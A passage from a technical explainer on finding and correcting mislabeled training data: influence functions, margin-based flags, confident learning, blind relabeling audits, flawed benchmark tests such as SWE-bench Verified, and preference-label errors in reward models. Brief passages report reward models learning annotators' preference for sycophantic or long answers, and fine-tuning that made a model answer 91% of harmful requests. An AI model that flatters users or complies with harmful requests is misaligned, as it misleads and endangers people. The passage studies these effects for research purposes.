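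If training stops before reaching a minimum, the gradient of the average loss isn't zero, and the second step of the derivation fails. This applies to the five-epoch networks that Jung and colleagues used. Influence scores from these networks may still rank examples usefully, but they don't estimate what would happen after removing an example and training to a minimum.

Even an exact calculation might not settle a dispute. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the effect of removing one example is highly sensitive to randomness in training. If changing the random seed shifts the loss on the disputed photograph by 0.05, a predicted effect of 0.01 is hard to interpret.

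Scores for single examples can also miss the effect of a group. In the one-weight model, the summed estimates for five of the ten unmatched photographs predict that removing them raises $w$ by 0.50, but the exact increase is 0.69. For all ten, the predicted increase is 1.0, but the exact weight grows without limit because no exceptions remain in the data. Single-example scores can also miss the source of a shortcut learned from thousands of photographs of cows on grass, because removing any one of them changes almost nothing.

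*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) instead scores a whole subset of training examples by how much removing it increases the model's uncertainty about a query. The score is meant to credit examples that reduce the model's uncertainty, not ones with noisy labels.

### Tests on language models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) scaled influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters, whereas the largest earlier application was to an image model with 300 million. It is harder to establish whether the method retrieves the right training texts.

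Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests with answers. For each harmful answer the model then gave, they checked whether the most influential training example was also harmful. When half of the training examples were harmful, three influence methods succeeded 92.5% to 95% of the time. When 8% were harmful, the same methods succeeded 0.1% to 7.3% of the time, no better than picking at random. Simply comparing the model's internal representations succeeded over 97% of the time.

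They also question whether changes in parameters reflect changes in behavior. Fine-tuning on harmful examples moved the parameters about as far as fine-tuning on harmless ones, but the share of harmful requests the model answered rose to 91% with the harmful examples and stayed below 1% with the harmless ones.

This test counts a retrieved example as correct if it belongs to the expected category, which favors methods that match topics. Li, Zhao and colleagues also retrained models on the selected examples in three other tasks, and the examples chosen by representation worked better in two of them. But matching representations would be risky in a dispute about a shortcut, since a network can represent images as similar because of their backgrounds.

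Gradient methods do better in other tests. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) tested how well different methods find 66 toxic examples in a pool of 10,000, scoring each by its average precision over the whole ranking, where 1 is perfect. Comparing gradients without a Hessian scored 0.66, while matching representations scored 0.40 and BM25, a standard keyword search method, scored 0.29. DataInf, which approximates the inverse Hessian, scored only 0.15. The choice of approximation can therefore matter more than the choice between gradients and representations.

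The most careful test so far is by Sindlinger and colleagues, who retrained models to check where they had learned something. They used GPT-2-style models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The design had three steps:

1. Find all training sentences with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a mention of both parts of a fact.
2. Train one model on the whole corpus and another without those sentences. Keep only the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
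3. Check whether influence functions retrieve the removed sentences for those questions.

For words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, removing the relevant sentences lowered the largest model's accuracy from 86% to 54%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model had learned this construction largely from those sentences.

Sindlinger and colleagues ranked each training sentence by its influence on the correct version of the test sentence minus its influence on a wrong version. The table shows the share of the top ten retrieved sentences that had the property, taking the highest result from three ways of approximating the Hessian.

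| Property | Highest share |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars" and similar | 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words such as "anymore" | 51% |
| "Himself" and "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain corpus | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

BM25 found the sentences with "himself" and "herself" every time and did as well as the best influence method on word order in questions, but it did worse on the other properties. Among the influence methods, K-FAC, which approximates the curvature of each layer, was the most consistent, and comparing gradients without curvature was the weakest.

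Many of the other retrieved sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, can help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". For facts, 66% of the top ten Wikipedia sentences named only one of the two things in question, such as Paris without France, and 19% named both. Such a list doesn't show that the model had no evidence for its answer. All of these models used a single random seed, so the study doesn't measure how much the lists change between runs.

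For a disputed label, an overseer could likewise subtract each training photograph's influence on "camel" from its influence on "cow" for the same image, which cancels whatever supports both answers. In the experiments, subtraction was essential for two of the four constructions but made little difference for the other two or for facts.

### Tracing a concept

A query contains many details besides the one in dispute, and retrieval can match any of them. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the loss on the query with the strength of a chosen concept inside the model. They represent the concept as a direction $v$ in the activations of one layer, and measure how each training example affects the activation $a(x')$ along it:

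$$I_v(z) = \nabla_\theta \big(v^\top a(x')\big)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

In one case, a model gave violent advice about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions retrieved groups of training text about legal terms, tax relief and food. Influence functions that used a direction for "evil" retrieved groups about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

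Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on datasets in which half of the examples contained bad medical advice, insecure code or similar faults. They then removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained. Concept influence reduced the unwanted behavior more than ordinary influence functions did on every dataset, and both methods took roughly 20 minutes for 1,000 examples. A simpler version, which only measures how strongly each example activates the direction, took one minute, but it sometimes failed completely when the training data was unlike the test questions.

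In the camel example, an overseer could choose a direction for "grass" and find which photographs led the network to use it, but only if they already suspected the grass. Someone also has to choose the examples that define the direction, so it can have the same blind spots as a trusted set.

### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting

A high influence score does not guarantee that changing an example's weight will change the model. Luo, Wang and colleagues tested this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) on four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used influence functions to find the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples that most encouraged or discouraged declining to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their responses, but not the questions, shifted the behavior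 strongly in the intended direction and worked better than rewriting randomly chosen examples.

A similar pattern appeared when the behavior was refusing harmful requests. On one benchmark, the original model scored 0.792. Doubling the weight of the examples that most encouraged refusal lowered the score to 0.779. Rewriting those examples as refusals raised it to 0.880, while rewriting random examples gave 0.795. The rewritten data also made the model refuse harmless requests more often.

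The one-weight model may explain why rewriting an example can do more than deleting it. Suppose one of the 90 matching photographs is a camel on grass mislabeled "cow". The model already fits that label, so the gradient is only −0.1, and deleting the photograph changes $w$ by about −0.011. Correcting the label to "camel" changes the gradient to +0.9 and moves $w$ by −0.111, ten times as far. For a cow on grass mislabeled "camel", deletion moves $w$ by 0.100 and correction by 0.111, so relabeling gains little over deletion. If that animal is actually a camel, both changes strengthen the shortcut, but relabeling also puts a wrong label in the data.

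## Deciding which side to trust for the flagged examples

Correcting a label helps only if the label is wrong, and none of the measurements so far can establish that alone. Used in order, they can narrow a large dataset down to a number of examples that people can check:

1. Flag the examples whose labels the network resists, using AUM, second-split forgetting or a similar score.
2. Test for a shortcut by separating the flags on which a biased network is confident from those on which its prediction is divided.
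3. Trace the network's rival answer to the training examples that support it, and check whether they share the disputed object or only its surroundings.
4. Have people relabel a random sample from each group without seeing the assigned label or the network's answer.
5. Intervene by removing the suspected shortcut from the input, or by retraining with the disputed labels changed.
6. Correct the label, keep it, or keep it and give the example more weight.

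The first three steps take little effort, but they depend on a network that learned from the disputed labels. Relabeling is the first step that adds an independent judgment of the right answer. Each pattern below supports one explanation but doesn't rule out another.

| Pattern | Explanation it favors | Explanation it cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Low AUM, and a biased network confidently gives another answer | Wrong label | An exception whose true feature is faint |
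| Low AUM, and the biased network's prediction is divided | Exception to a shortcut | An ambiguous image, or a wrong label the network has begun to memorize |
| Forgotten early on a second split | Wrong label | Exception to a shortcut |
| Learned late but retained on a second split | Rare or complex example | A wrong label in a rare group |
| Memorized, and helps on a similar test example | Rare but correct example | The same mistake on both labels |
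| Rival answer rests on examples that share only the background | Shortcut | A wrong label on an image where the shortcut happens to be right |
| Answer changes to the assigned label when the background is removed | Exception to a shortcut | An edit that damaged the image |
| Answer matches the label only while the background is present | Wrong label that fits the shortcut | A correct label on an object that is hard to see |
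| Blind annotators agree on another label | Wrong label | Annotators who share the supervisor's mistake |

### How many flags are wrong labels

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dataset has 50,000 examples, of which 1,000 have wrong labels and 2,500 others are correctly labeled exceptions to a shortcut. A detector flags 90% of the wrong labels, 60% of the exceptions and 1% of everything else. The overseer then keeps only the flagged examples that have low entropy under a biased network. This keeps 90% of the flagged wrong labels, 20% of the flagged exceptions and 90% of the other flagged examples.

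| Kind of example | In the dataset | Flagged | Flagged, low entropy | Flagged, high entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 1,000 | 900 | 810 | 90 |
| Exception, correct label | 2,500 | 1,500 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Other, correct label | 46,500 | 465 | 418 | 47 |
| Total | 50,000 | 2,865 | 1,528 | 1,337 |
| Share with wrong labels | 2% | 31% | 53% | 7% |

The detector flags nine in ten wrong labels, but more than two thirds of its flags are false alarms. Deleting every flagged example would remove 60% of the exceptions. Among the flagged examples with low entropy, the share of wrong labels rises to 53%, which is still little better than chance for judging any single example. The entropy test is more useful for the high-entropy group, where about 90% of the examples are exceptions, so the overseer has a good reason to keep them.

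The true counts are unknown in practice, so the overseer has to measure the last row by checking labels.

### What people found when they checked the flags

The largest early check of this kind used confident learning, a method that *Confident Learning* (2019) introduced. The method needs predicted probabilities for each example from a model that did not train on it. Cross-validation can supply these by training on part of the data and predicting the rest. The method sets each class's threshold to the average probability that the model gives that class on examples with its label. If the threshold for "cow" is 0.7 and a photograph labeled "camel" gets a cow probability of 0.8, the method counts the photograph as a likely cow with the wrong label.

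These counts give an estimated table of assigned labels against true ones, and its off-diagonal entries add up to an estimated error rate $\rho$. Out of $n$ examples, the method flags the $\rho n$ with the lowest margins, measured here in probabilities. The thresholds account for classes on which the model is generally less confident. But the method assumes that the chance of a labeling error depends only on the true class, and this assumption fails if annotators mislabel camels mainly when the camels stand on grass.

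*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) applied confident learning to ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. Five crowdworkers judged each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they judged a random sample of the flagged examples. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. On average across the datasets, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags, ranging from 15% on MNIST to 90% on a collection of audio clips. The confirmed errors imply an average error rate of at least 3.3%.

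When a flagged label is wrong, the model's answer may be wrong too. On ImageNet, workers rejected the assigned label for 2,916 of 5,440 flagged images, but a majority chose the model's answer for only 1,428. Replacing every flagged label with the model's answer would therefore have matched the workers' majority choice for about one image in four.

In later audits, the share of flagged examples with wrong labels varied just as widely. *Hard or Mislabeled?* compared ImageNet's test labels with a newer human relabeling. Among images that all 66 classifiers in one comparison got wrong, 61% were mislabeled, against 11.1% overall. Only 11% of the images they all got wrong were correctly labeled, showed a single object, and had nothing in them that any classifier named. Agreement among models was much weaker evidence of a wrong label in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit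 of tests of cybersecurity knowledge. It flagged questions on which most models gave the same answer but the answer key gave a different one. An automated check against published sources found that the key was wrong for 23.8% of the checked flags and right for 65.4%. Two people then reviewed 50 of these verdicts and confirmed 46.

These audits mostly count false alarms. Finding the errors a detector misses also requires checking examples it did not flag. Experts who examined 1,000 unflagged ImageNet images for Northcutt and colleagues found a problem with 16% of the labels. Flagged images had problems 2.6 times as often, but the unflagged group was much larger and contained most of the problems.

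For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) and their team reviewed all 400,000 labels in a collection of scanned documents from tobacco litigation and found errors in about 10.5%. They could therefore measure how many bad labels confident learning missed. On the test pages, 40% to 57% of the labels it flagged were wrong or uncertain, depending on the model, but it found only 10.5% to 22.8% of all such labels. The errors followed patterns, such as memos labeled as letters, and the models had learned these patterns.

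The most accurate of the eleven models also found the fewest errors. Northcutt and colleagues saw something similar on the ImageNet images whose labels people had corrected. NASNet, a large network, ranked first of 34 by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Some of that reversal may come from including only images for which people confirmed a ResNet-50's prediction, which favors similar networks. Still, an overseer shouldn't assume that the model with the best test score is the best one for checking labels.

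### Relabeling a random sample blind

In a blind relabeling, annotators see the input and the labeling instructions, but not the assigned label, the network's answer or the reason for the check. The batch should include unflagged examples, so that being in it doesn't suggest an error. Northcutt and colleagues' workers weren't blind in this sense, since they chose between the assigned label, the model's label, both and neither. The experts spent 67 seconds per image, compared with the workers' 5, and chose "neither" for 10.6% of the flagged images, compared with the workers' 6.4%.

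Showing annotators the model's answer can change theirs. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 people who labeled the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Some saw labels suggested by a language model and often adopted them. This significantly changed the distribution of labels, and the model's measured performance rose when the researchers scored it against the resulting labels. The suggestions didn't make annotators faster, but most groups that saw them reported more confidence. These annotators failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the others, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the effect. If annotators see the network's answer while settling a disputed label, the same influence would make the network look right more often than it is.

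Model output can still help later. The annotation study *WhoSaidIt* (2026) shows annotators the output only after they have made their first judgment. They can then notice something they overlooked, and the first judgment remains on record.

Several annotators are better than one if their mistakes are independent. If each is right 80% of the time, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. But if the grass misleads people too, so that each recognizes camels on grass only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time. Adding annotators then makes the wrong verdict look more certain. Better instructions, a clearer image or an expert would help more.

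Someone also has to settle disagreements. In Northcutt and colleagues' review, at least two experts judged each image and agreed on 77%. All the experts then discussed the rest until they reached a consensus. Larson and Leach first wrote criteria for each category, which the original dataset lacked. Their project lead then reviewed every label that an annotator had rejected or marked as unsure, along with a sample of the accepted ones, which could catch errors the annotators had missed.

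Mixing in examples with known answers shows how often annotators miss errors. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, one annotator labeled images from sources without an existing relabeling and found 41% of the labels wrong. On control images, whose correct labels were known, the annotator missed 4 of 14 wrong labels and rejected no correct ones. Dividing 41% by the detection rate of 10/14 gives an estimate that 57% of the labels were wrong, but with only 14 wrong labels among the controls, the plausible range is 40% to 90%.

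Models can't yet replace human review of the flagged labels. When a label counted as rejected only if two recent vision-language models both rejected it, the pair found 68% of the wrong labels on ImageNet images that other classifiers had misclassified. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an earlier network misclassified them, the same pair found one of the 14 wrong labels that a human annotator had found.

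For a simple random sample, the number of examples to check depends on the margin of error $m$:

$$n_0 = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{m^2}, \qquad n = \frac{n_0}{1 + (n_0 - 1)/N}$$

Here $p$ is the share of wrong labels, $N$ is the size of the group, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. With the cautious value $p = 0.5$, estimating the share of wrong labels among the 1,528 low-entropy flags in the invented example takes about 90 checks for a margin of 10 percentage points and about 310 for a margin of 5. Errors among unflagged examples are harder to rule out. Even if 300 random checks find none, the true rate could still be about 1%, or about 470 errors among 47,135 examples.

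Sampling some groups more heavily can reduce the number of expert reviews needed. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) audited 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya. Their method checks more records from large groups whose correctness is uncertain, then weights each result by the inverse of its chance of selection so that the uneven sampling doesn't bias the estimate. It typically needed 603 expert reviews to estimate the error rate within 2 points, compared with 4,154 for a standard bound that makes no assumptions about the errors. The stated confidence level still holds if the auditor stops as soon as the estimate is precise enough.

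Lin and colleagues' method can also direct the checks toward errors that matter for a chosen result. Labeling cattle as a lion adds a rare species to the count, while confusing two common species changes little. The submitted labels gave a biodiversity score of 8.16, and the corrected labels gave 4.94.

### When the grader is at fault

The supervisor in a dispute can be an automatic rule. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems, a model gets a description of a real software issue and the code from before the fix. The model writes a change, and tests it can't see determine whether the change is correct. Before the benchmark's release in 2024, three experts reviewed each problem to remove unfair tests.

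OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked every issue they raised. The audit found that 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws in the tests or the description:

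- In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description did not ask for. One description covered one of three related bugs, but the tests covered all three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

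The 59.4% error rate applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which o3 often failed. But even if every other problem in the benchmark were sound, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16% of the 500. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on the research group's own runs of the benchmark, now marks the benchmark as flawed and mentions an earlier error estimate of 5% to 10%.

Passing a faulty test can also be informative. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description. On one of them, the hidden tests required a particular parameter, and in its written reasoning the model recalled that parameter from the software's release notes. It matched the tests because it had already seen the answer, as happens with a memorized wrong label.

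OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731. Five engineers per task formed their own judgments before seeing the automated analysis, and their review identified 249 broken tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, identified 200. The two reviews differed most on tests that were too weak to catch incomplete solutions. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

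Tests that are too lenient produce no disagreement, because the model's wrong solution gets a passing grade. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of the original projects to review changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and the maintainers would not have accepted many of the changes. An overseer who audits only failures would find the unfairly strict tests but miss the lenient ones.

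### Editing out the suspected shortcut

If a network answers "cow" because of the grass, removing the grass should change its answer. Removing the grass is a counterfactual edit, which changes one feature of an input and leaves the rest alone. The choice of edit matters, as the earlier two-feature model shows. That model adds 2 for a cow's shape or −2 for a camel's, then 2.7 for grass or −2.7 for desert, and answers "cow" if the total is positive.

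| Background | Camel on grass, labeled "camel" | Cow on grass, labeled "camel" |
|---|---|---|
| Original grass | +0.7, "cow" | +4.7, "cow" |
| Removed | −2.0, "camel" | +2.0, "cow" |
| Replaced with desert | −4.7, "camel" | −0.7, "camel" |

Removing the background separates the two cases, because the network can then use only the animal's shape. Replacing the background with desert changes both answers to "camel", because the network's background shortcut now favors that answer and outweighs the shape. An overseer who tried only the replacement would conclude that both labels were correct. It is also safer to use a network that trained without the disputed photograph.

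Larson and Leach made such an edit to a whole dataset. About 92% of their documents were stamped with an identification code from the litigation. The codes have nothing to do with the type of document, but a classifier that used only the codes was right 69% of the time across 16 categories. Erasing them from the test pages lowered the accuracy of seven image models by 3.1 to 4.8 points. The accuracy of Donut, a publicly available document model, fell from 95.2% to 84.2%.

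A drop in accuracy could mean that the model relied on the codes, or that erasing them made the pages harder to read. To tell these apart, Larson and Leach ran a control with models that had never trained on this dataset. Most of them did slightly better without the codes. One did worse, but only on folder covers, where the code was often one of the few marks on the page.

The codes mattered most on pages whose content did not clearly support the assigned label. Erasing the codes lowered the image models' scores by 11.6 to 18.3 points on test pages that fit no category, fit several, or left the reviewers unsure, compared with 2.2 to 3.6 points on the other test pages. The models had been using the codes to reproduce doubtful labels. A counterfactual edit can therefore also expose wrong labels that match the shortcut, such as "cow" for the camel on grass.

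The other intervention is to retrain with the disputed labels changed and compare the two networks on data whose labels come from elsewhere. Changing a whole group of labels at once makes the effect easier to see. When Larson and Leach retrained on corrected labels, accuracy on about 1,000 documents from other sources rose by 10 to 15.7 points for the image models. For LayoutLMv3, which reads both text and images, it rose from 83.7% to 97.2%, almost entirely because the model now recognized handwritten pages. (Some of the gain may come from using the same written criteria for the corrections and the new test documents.)

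The original test labels would have been unreliable for this comparison, because a test set from the same supervisor gives a model a higher score for learning the supervisor's errors. On test pages with a corrected label, LayoutLMv3 trained on the original labels predicted the old, wrong label 75.8% of the time and the right one 15.7% of the time.

### Questions with no single right label

Sometimes a careful review shows that neither side is simply wrong. Larson and Leach separated documents with a better label available (3.84% of the collection) from those that fit several categories (1.49%) and those that fit none (5.17%). Relabeling can correct only the first group. The documents that fit no category reflect a fault in the list of categories.

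The estimated error rate can change greatly depending on how an auditor counts pictures that show more than one object. Northcutt and colleagues estimate that nearly 20% of ImageNet's test labels have problems, including those of unflagged images. But more than half of the problems their experts found in unflagged images were pictures that showed both the labeled object and another one. Leaving those out lowers the estimate to about 9%, close to the 11.1% in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, which counts a label as correct if the labeled object is anywhere in the picture.

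Models tend to fail on the same questions that divide people. For 19% of the questions in VQA v2, a set of questions about images with ten human answers each, fewer than half of the annotators gave the official answer. That share was 66% among the questions that all six tested models failed. Confident learning doesn't reliably identify such cases, since *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the CIFAR-10 images flagged by this method did not match the ones people were unsure about.

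When annotators disagree, an overseer can train on the share who chose each label, or accept any answer that enough people gave. If the disagreement comes from unclear instructions, a new rule may resolve it. Larson and Leach found scanned checks in both the budget and invoice categories, and assigned them all to budget because checks were more common there. An "invoice" label on a check is an error only under that rule, so it isn't evidence that the original annotators were careless.

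### Correcting, keeping or reweighting

When blind annotators agree on a label other than the assigned one, the overseer should use their label, whether or not it matches the network's answer. If they confirm the assigned label and the network gives that label too once the shortcut is removed, the overseer should give the example more weight. If they confirm it but there is no sign of a shortcut, the overseer should keep the example as it is, since it may be rare or complex.

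For flagged examples that nobody has checked, the decision depends on the share of wrong labels in their group and on the cost of each mistake. Suppose losing a correctly labeled example does $c$ times as much harm as keeping a wrong label. Deleting a group with a share $p$ of wrong labels then pays only if

$$p > (1-p)\,c, \quad \text{or} \quad c < \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For the low-entropy flags in the invented example, $p$ is 0.53, so deletion helps only if $c$ is below about 1.13. The 300 exceptions in that group could easily push $c$ above that. Checking all 1,528 flags would be safer, and would take about 85 hours of annotator time with three annotators per example and the 67 seconds per judgment that Northcutt and colleagues' experts needed.

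## Applying the tests to human preference labels

Developers often train chatbots on people's judgments of the chatbots' answers. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks the one they judge better. A reward model learns from many such choices to score answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly, so errors that the reward model learns can spread to the chatbot.

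### The reward difference as a margin

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. If the rewards for the chosen and rejected answers are $r_w$ and $r_l$, the model's probability for the annotator's choice and the resulting loss are

$$P = \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \ell = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

This loss is cross-entropy with two classes, one for each answer, and the rewards as logits. The difference $r_w - r_l$ is therefore the preference label's margin, which is negative when the reward model gives the rejected answer the higher reward.

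*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee et al., 2025) reproduces a pair from Anthropic-HH, a public set of human judgments on chatbot answers. A user asks whom to call when locked out of a car. The annotator chose a long answer that recommends an app for getting a jump-start over a short one that suggests the car maker's roadside assistance number. Suppose a reward model gives the long answer 1.2 and the short one 2.0. The label's margin is −0.8, its probability is 0.31 and its loss is 1.17. Reversing the label would change the margin to +0.8 and the loss to 0.37.

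An overseer can average these margins over training to get AUM, or count how often they turn negative to get forgetting events. AUM's threshold samples are harder to adapt because a preference pair has no extra class to use as a false label. The overseer could swap the labels of some random pairs instead, but if 20% of the labels are already wrong, about one swap in five will correct an error instead of creating one.

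### Disagreement, difficulty and shared habits

A negative margin is weaker evidence of an error in a preference label than in a photograph's label, because people can legitimately prefer different answers. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the reasons for disagreement into ten categories and found that most disagreements came from causes such as unclear prompts or differences in response style. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of 60% of annotators preferring direct answers and 40% preferring careful caveats. A Bradley–Terry model fits this split best with a reward difference of $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ in favor of directness. Every label from the 40% then has a margin of −0.41, although none of those annotators made a mistake.

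Errors also depend on how hard the pair is to judge. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator picks the worse answer about 5% of the time if the true rewards differ by 3, and 45% of the time if they differ by 0.2. Confident learning can't account for this because it estimates error rates by class, and the class of a preference pair is only which answer is better.

This makes estimates of the error rate uncertain. *PORT* (2026) cites studies that put the rate at 20% to 40% in common preference datasets. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used confident learning to flag 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF (also called Anthropic-HH), but only 3.6% in HelpSteer, another human-labeled dataset. These flags are unchecked. The paper also models reward by scoring each answer separately, so a "chosen" answer can look mislabeled merely because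 it is the better of two poor ones.

Annotators also share habits, such as favoring long or flattering answers. These habits cause systematic errors, and a reward model can learn the habits as shortcuts because length is easier to recognize than accuracy. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models used as judges in place of people often favor long and flattering answers too.

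### Finding labels that favor length or flattery

Min and colleagues tested whether influence functions could find labels that reflect these habits. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as a reward model on 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH, after changing some labels in one of two ways:

- For length, they reversed labels in favor of the longer answer, which changed 6.56% of the labels.
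- For flattery, or sycophancy, two language models rated each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers reversed a label when the chosen answer was less sycophantic than the other by under 1.5 points, which changed 4.17% of the labels.

They then estimated how each training pair affected the loss on a validation set chosen to oppose the habit. The "Concise" set contained 2,629 pairs in which annotators chose the shorter answer, and the "Less Sycophantic" set contained 171 in which they chose the less sycophantic one. A training pair was suspect if it raised the loss on the relevant set.

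The table gives the AUC for finding the reversed labels. Confidence is the reward model's probability for the assigned label, so it ranks pairs in the same order as the margin. The last two methods measure how far a training pair is from the validation pairs in the model's internal representation.

| Method | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on the validation set | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Confidence | 0.616 | 0.585 |
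| Entropy | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.582 | 0.533 |

At the same false-alarm rate, influence also found more of the reversed labels than GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro. About 50 checked validation pairs were enough to find either habit, but those pairs should resemble the training data. With pairs from another dataset, HelpSteer2, the AUC for length fell to 0.620.

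The flags would still need checking, because a cut-off that caught 80% of the labels reversed for length would also flag 34% of the others. That is about 790 reversed labels and 4,700 others, although some of the others were probably wrong to begin with.

Min and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure on the original labels and had four annotators judge the 100 most suspect pairs and 100 random ones. The annotators, two of whom co-wrote the paper, didn't see the original labels.

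| Pairs | Original label wrong | Original label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 flagged for length | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| 100 flagged for sycophancy | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| 100 random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

The flagged pairs had far more errors than the random ones, but reversing all 100 labels flagged for length would correct 47 and introduce 38 new errors. In the pairs that Min and colleagues examined, the long answers that annotators had chosen often contained factual mistakes. Those labels were wrong under the dataset's own instruction to pick the most helpful and honest answer.

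Retraining gave mixed results. After the researchers reversed the most suspect 9.84% of the labels in the length experiment, accuracy on the Concise set rose from 49.9% to 64.1%. On the remaining validation pairs, in which annotators had preferred the longer answer, it fell from 44.9% to 38.1%. These figures imply that overall accuracy rose only from about 47% to 49%, no better than guessing. The changes mostly made the model favor shorter answers. In the sycophancy experiment, overall accuracy rose from about 64% to 70%, so those changes probably did more than replace one bias with another.

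### When the model has learned the same habit

If annotators favor long answers and the reward model learns to do the same, its predictions will match their wrong labels, as the earlier linear model's predictions matched wrong labels that fit its shortcut. The labels with negative margins will be correct ones that favor a short answer, so removing them would strengthen the model's bias toward long answers.

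A validation set chosen against the habit can expose the errors because it doesn't rely on the model disagreeing with them. Suppose a reward model uses two features, quality and length, and length has twice the effect. Ignoring the Hessian, a training pair's influence on a validation pair gains or loses 1 depending on whether their labels favor quality in the same direction, and gains or loses 2 in the same way for length. If all the validation labels are correct, the influences are:

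| Training label | Validation labels favor short answers | Validation labels favor long answers | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, favors the long answer | −3 | +1 | −1 |
| Correct, favors the long answer | −1 | +3 | +1 |
| Correct, favors the short answer | +3 | −1 | +1 |

The wrong label gets the lowest score when the validation labels favor short answers. If they favor long answers instead, the wrong label looks helpful and a correct label for a short answer looks harmful. Min and colleagues observed this reversal when they used the validation pairs in which annotators had chosen the longer answer. The AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.202, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

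These two figures are almost mirror images, which suggests that the scores mostly reflected length. Annotators chose the shorter answer in 43% of the validation pairs. If the training pairs were similar, flagging every label that favored the longer answer would give an AUC of about 0.7. Influence did better, but it also risked flagging correct labels for long answers.

In the table, a balanced validation set separates wrong labels from correct ones without penalizing length. In the experiments, the full validation set could still detect the reversed labels, but less well than the Concise set. Once the effects of length cancel out, the method depends on how well the model detects quality, which these models did poorly.

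To build such a set, an overseer must suspect the habit and be able to measure it. Counting words is easy, but scoring sycophancy took two language models, whose ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with people's, compared with 0.62 between two people. The Concise set didn't require new labels, because a short answer that won despite a habit of favoring long ones was probably better. But the set doesn't protect against a habit that nobody thought of, such as favoring confident wording. Before building a set, an overseer can test a suspicion about length by adding empty sentences to an answer and checking whether its reward rises.

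### Correcting how a labeler judges

Min and colleagues also used influence functions to change how a labeler weighs different qualities. They simulated an expert, Alice, and a non-expert, Bob, using answers from HelpSteer2 that people had scored for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each labeler multiplied these scores by a set of weights and preferred the answer with the higher total. Alice's weights were 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33. Bob had five alternative sets of weights, one of which was 1.1, 1, 3.1 and 3.

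Suppose one answer scores a point higher on correctness and a point lower on verbosity than another. Alice favors it by 1.04 + 0.33 = 1.37, whereas Bob rejects it by 3 − 1.1 = 1.9. At the start, Bob's labels matched Alice's on about 73% of pairs. The correction had four steps:

1. Train a reward model on Bob's labels for 8,218 pairs.
2. Estimate how each of these pairs affects the loss on about 430 pairs that Alice labeled.
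3. Split Bob's pairs at the median influence into a helpful half and a harmful half.
4. Find the weights on the four scores that best separate the two halves, and give them to Bob.

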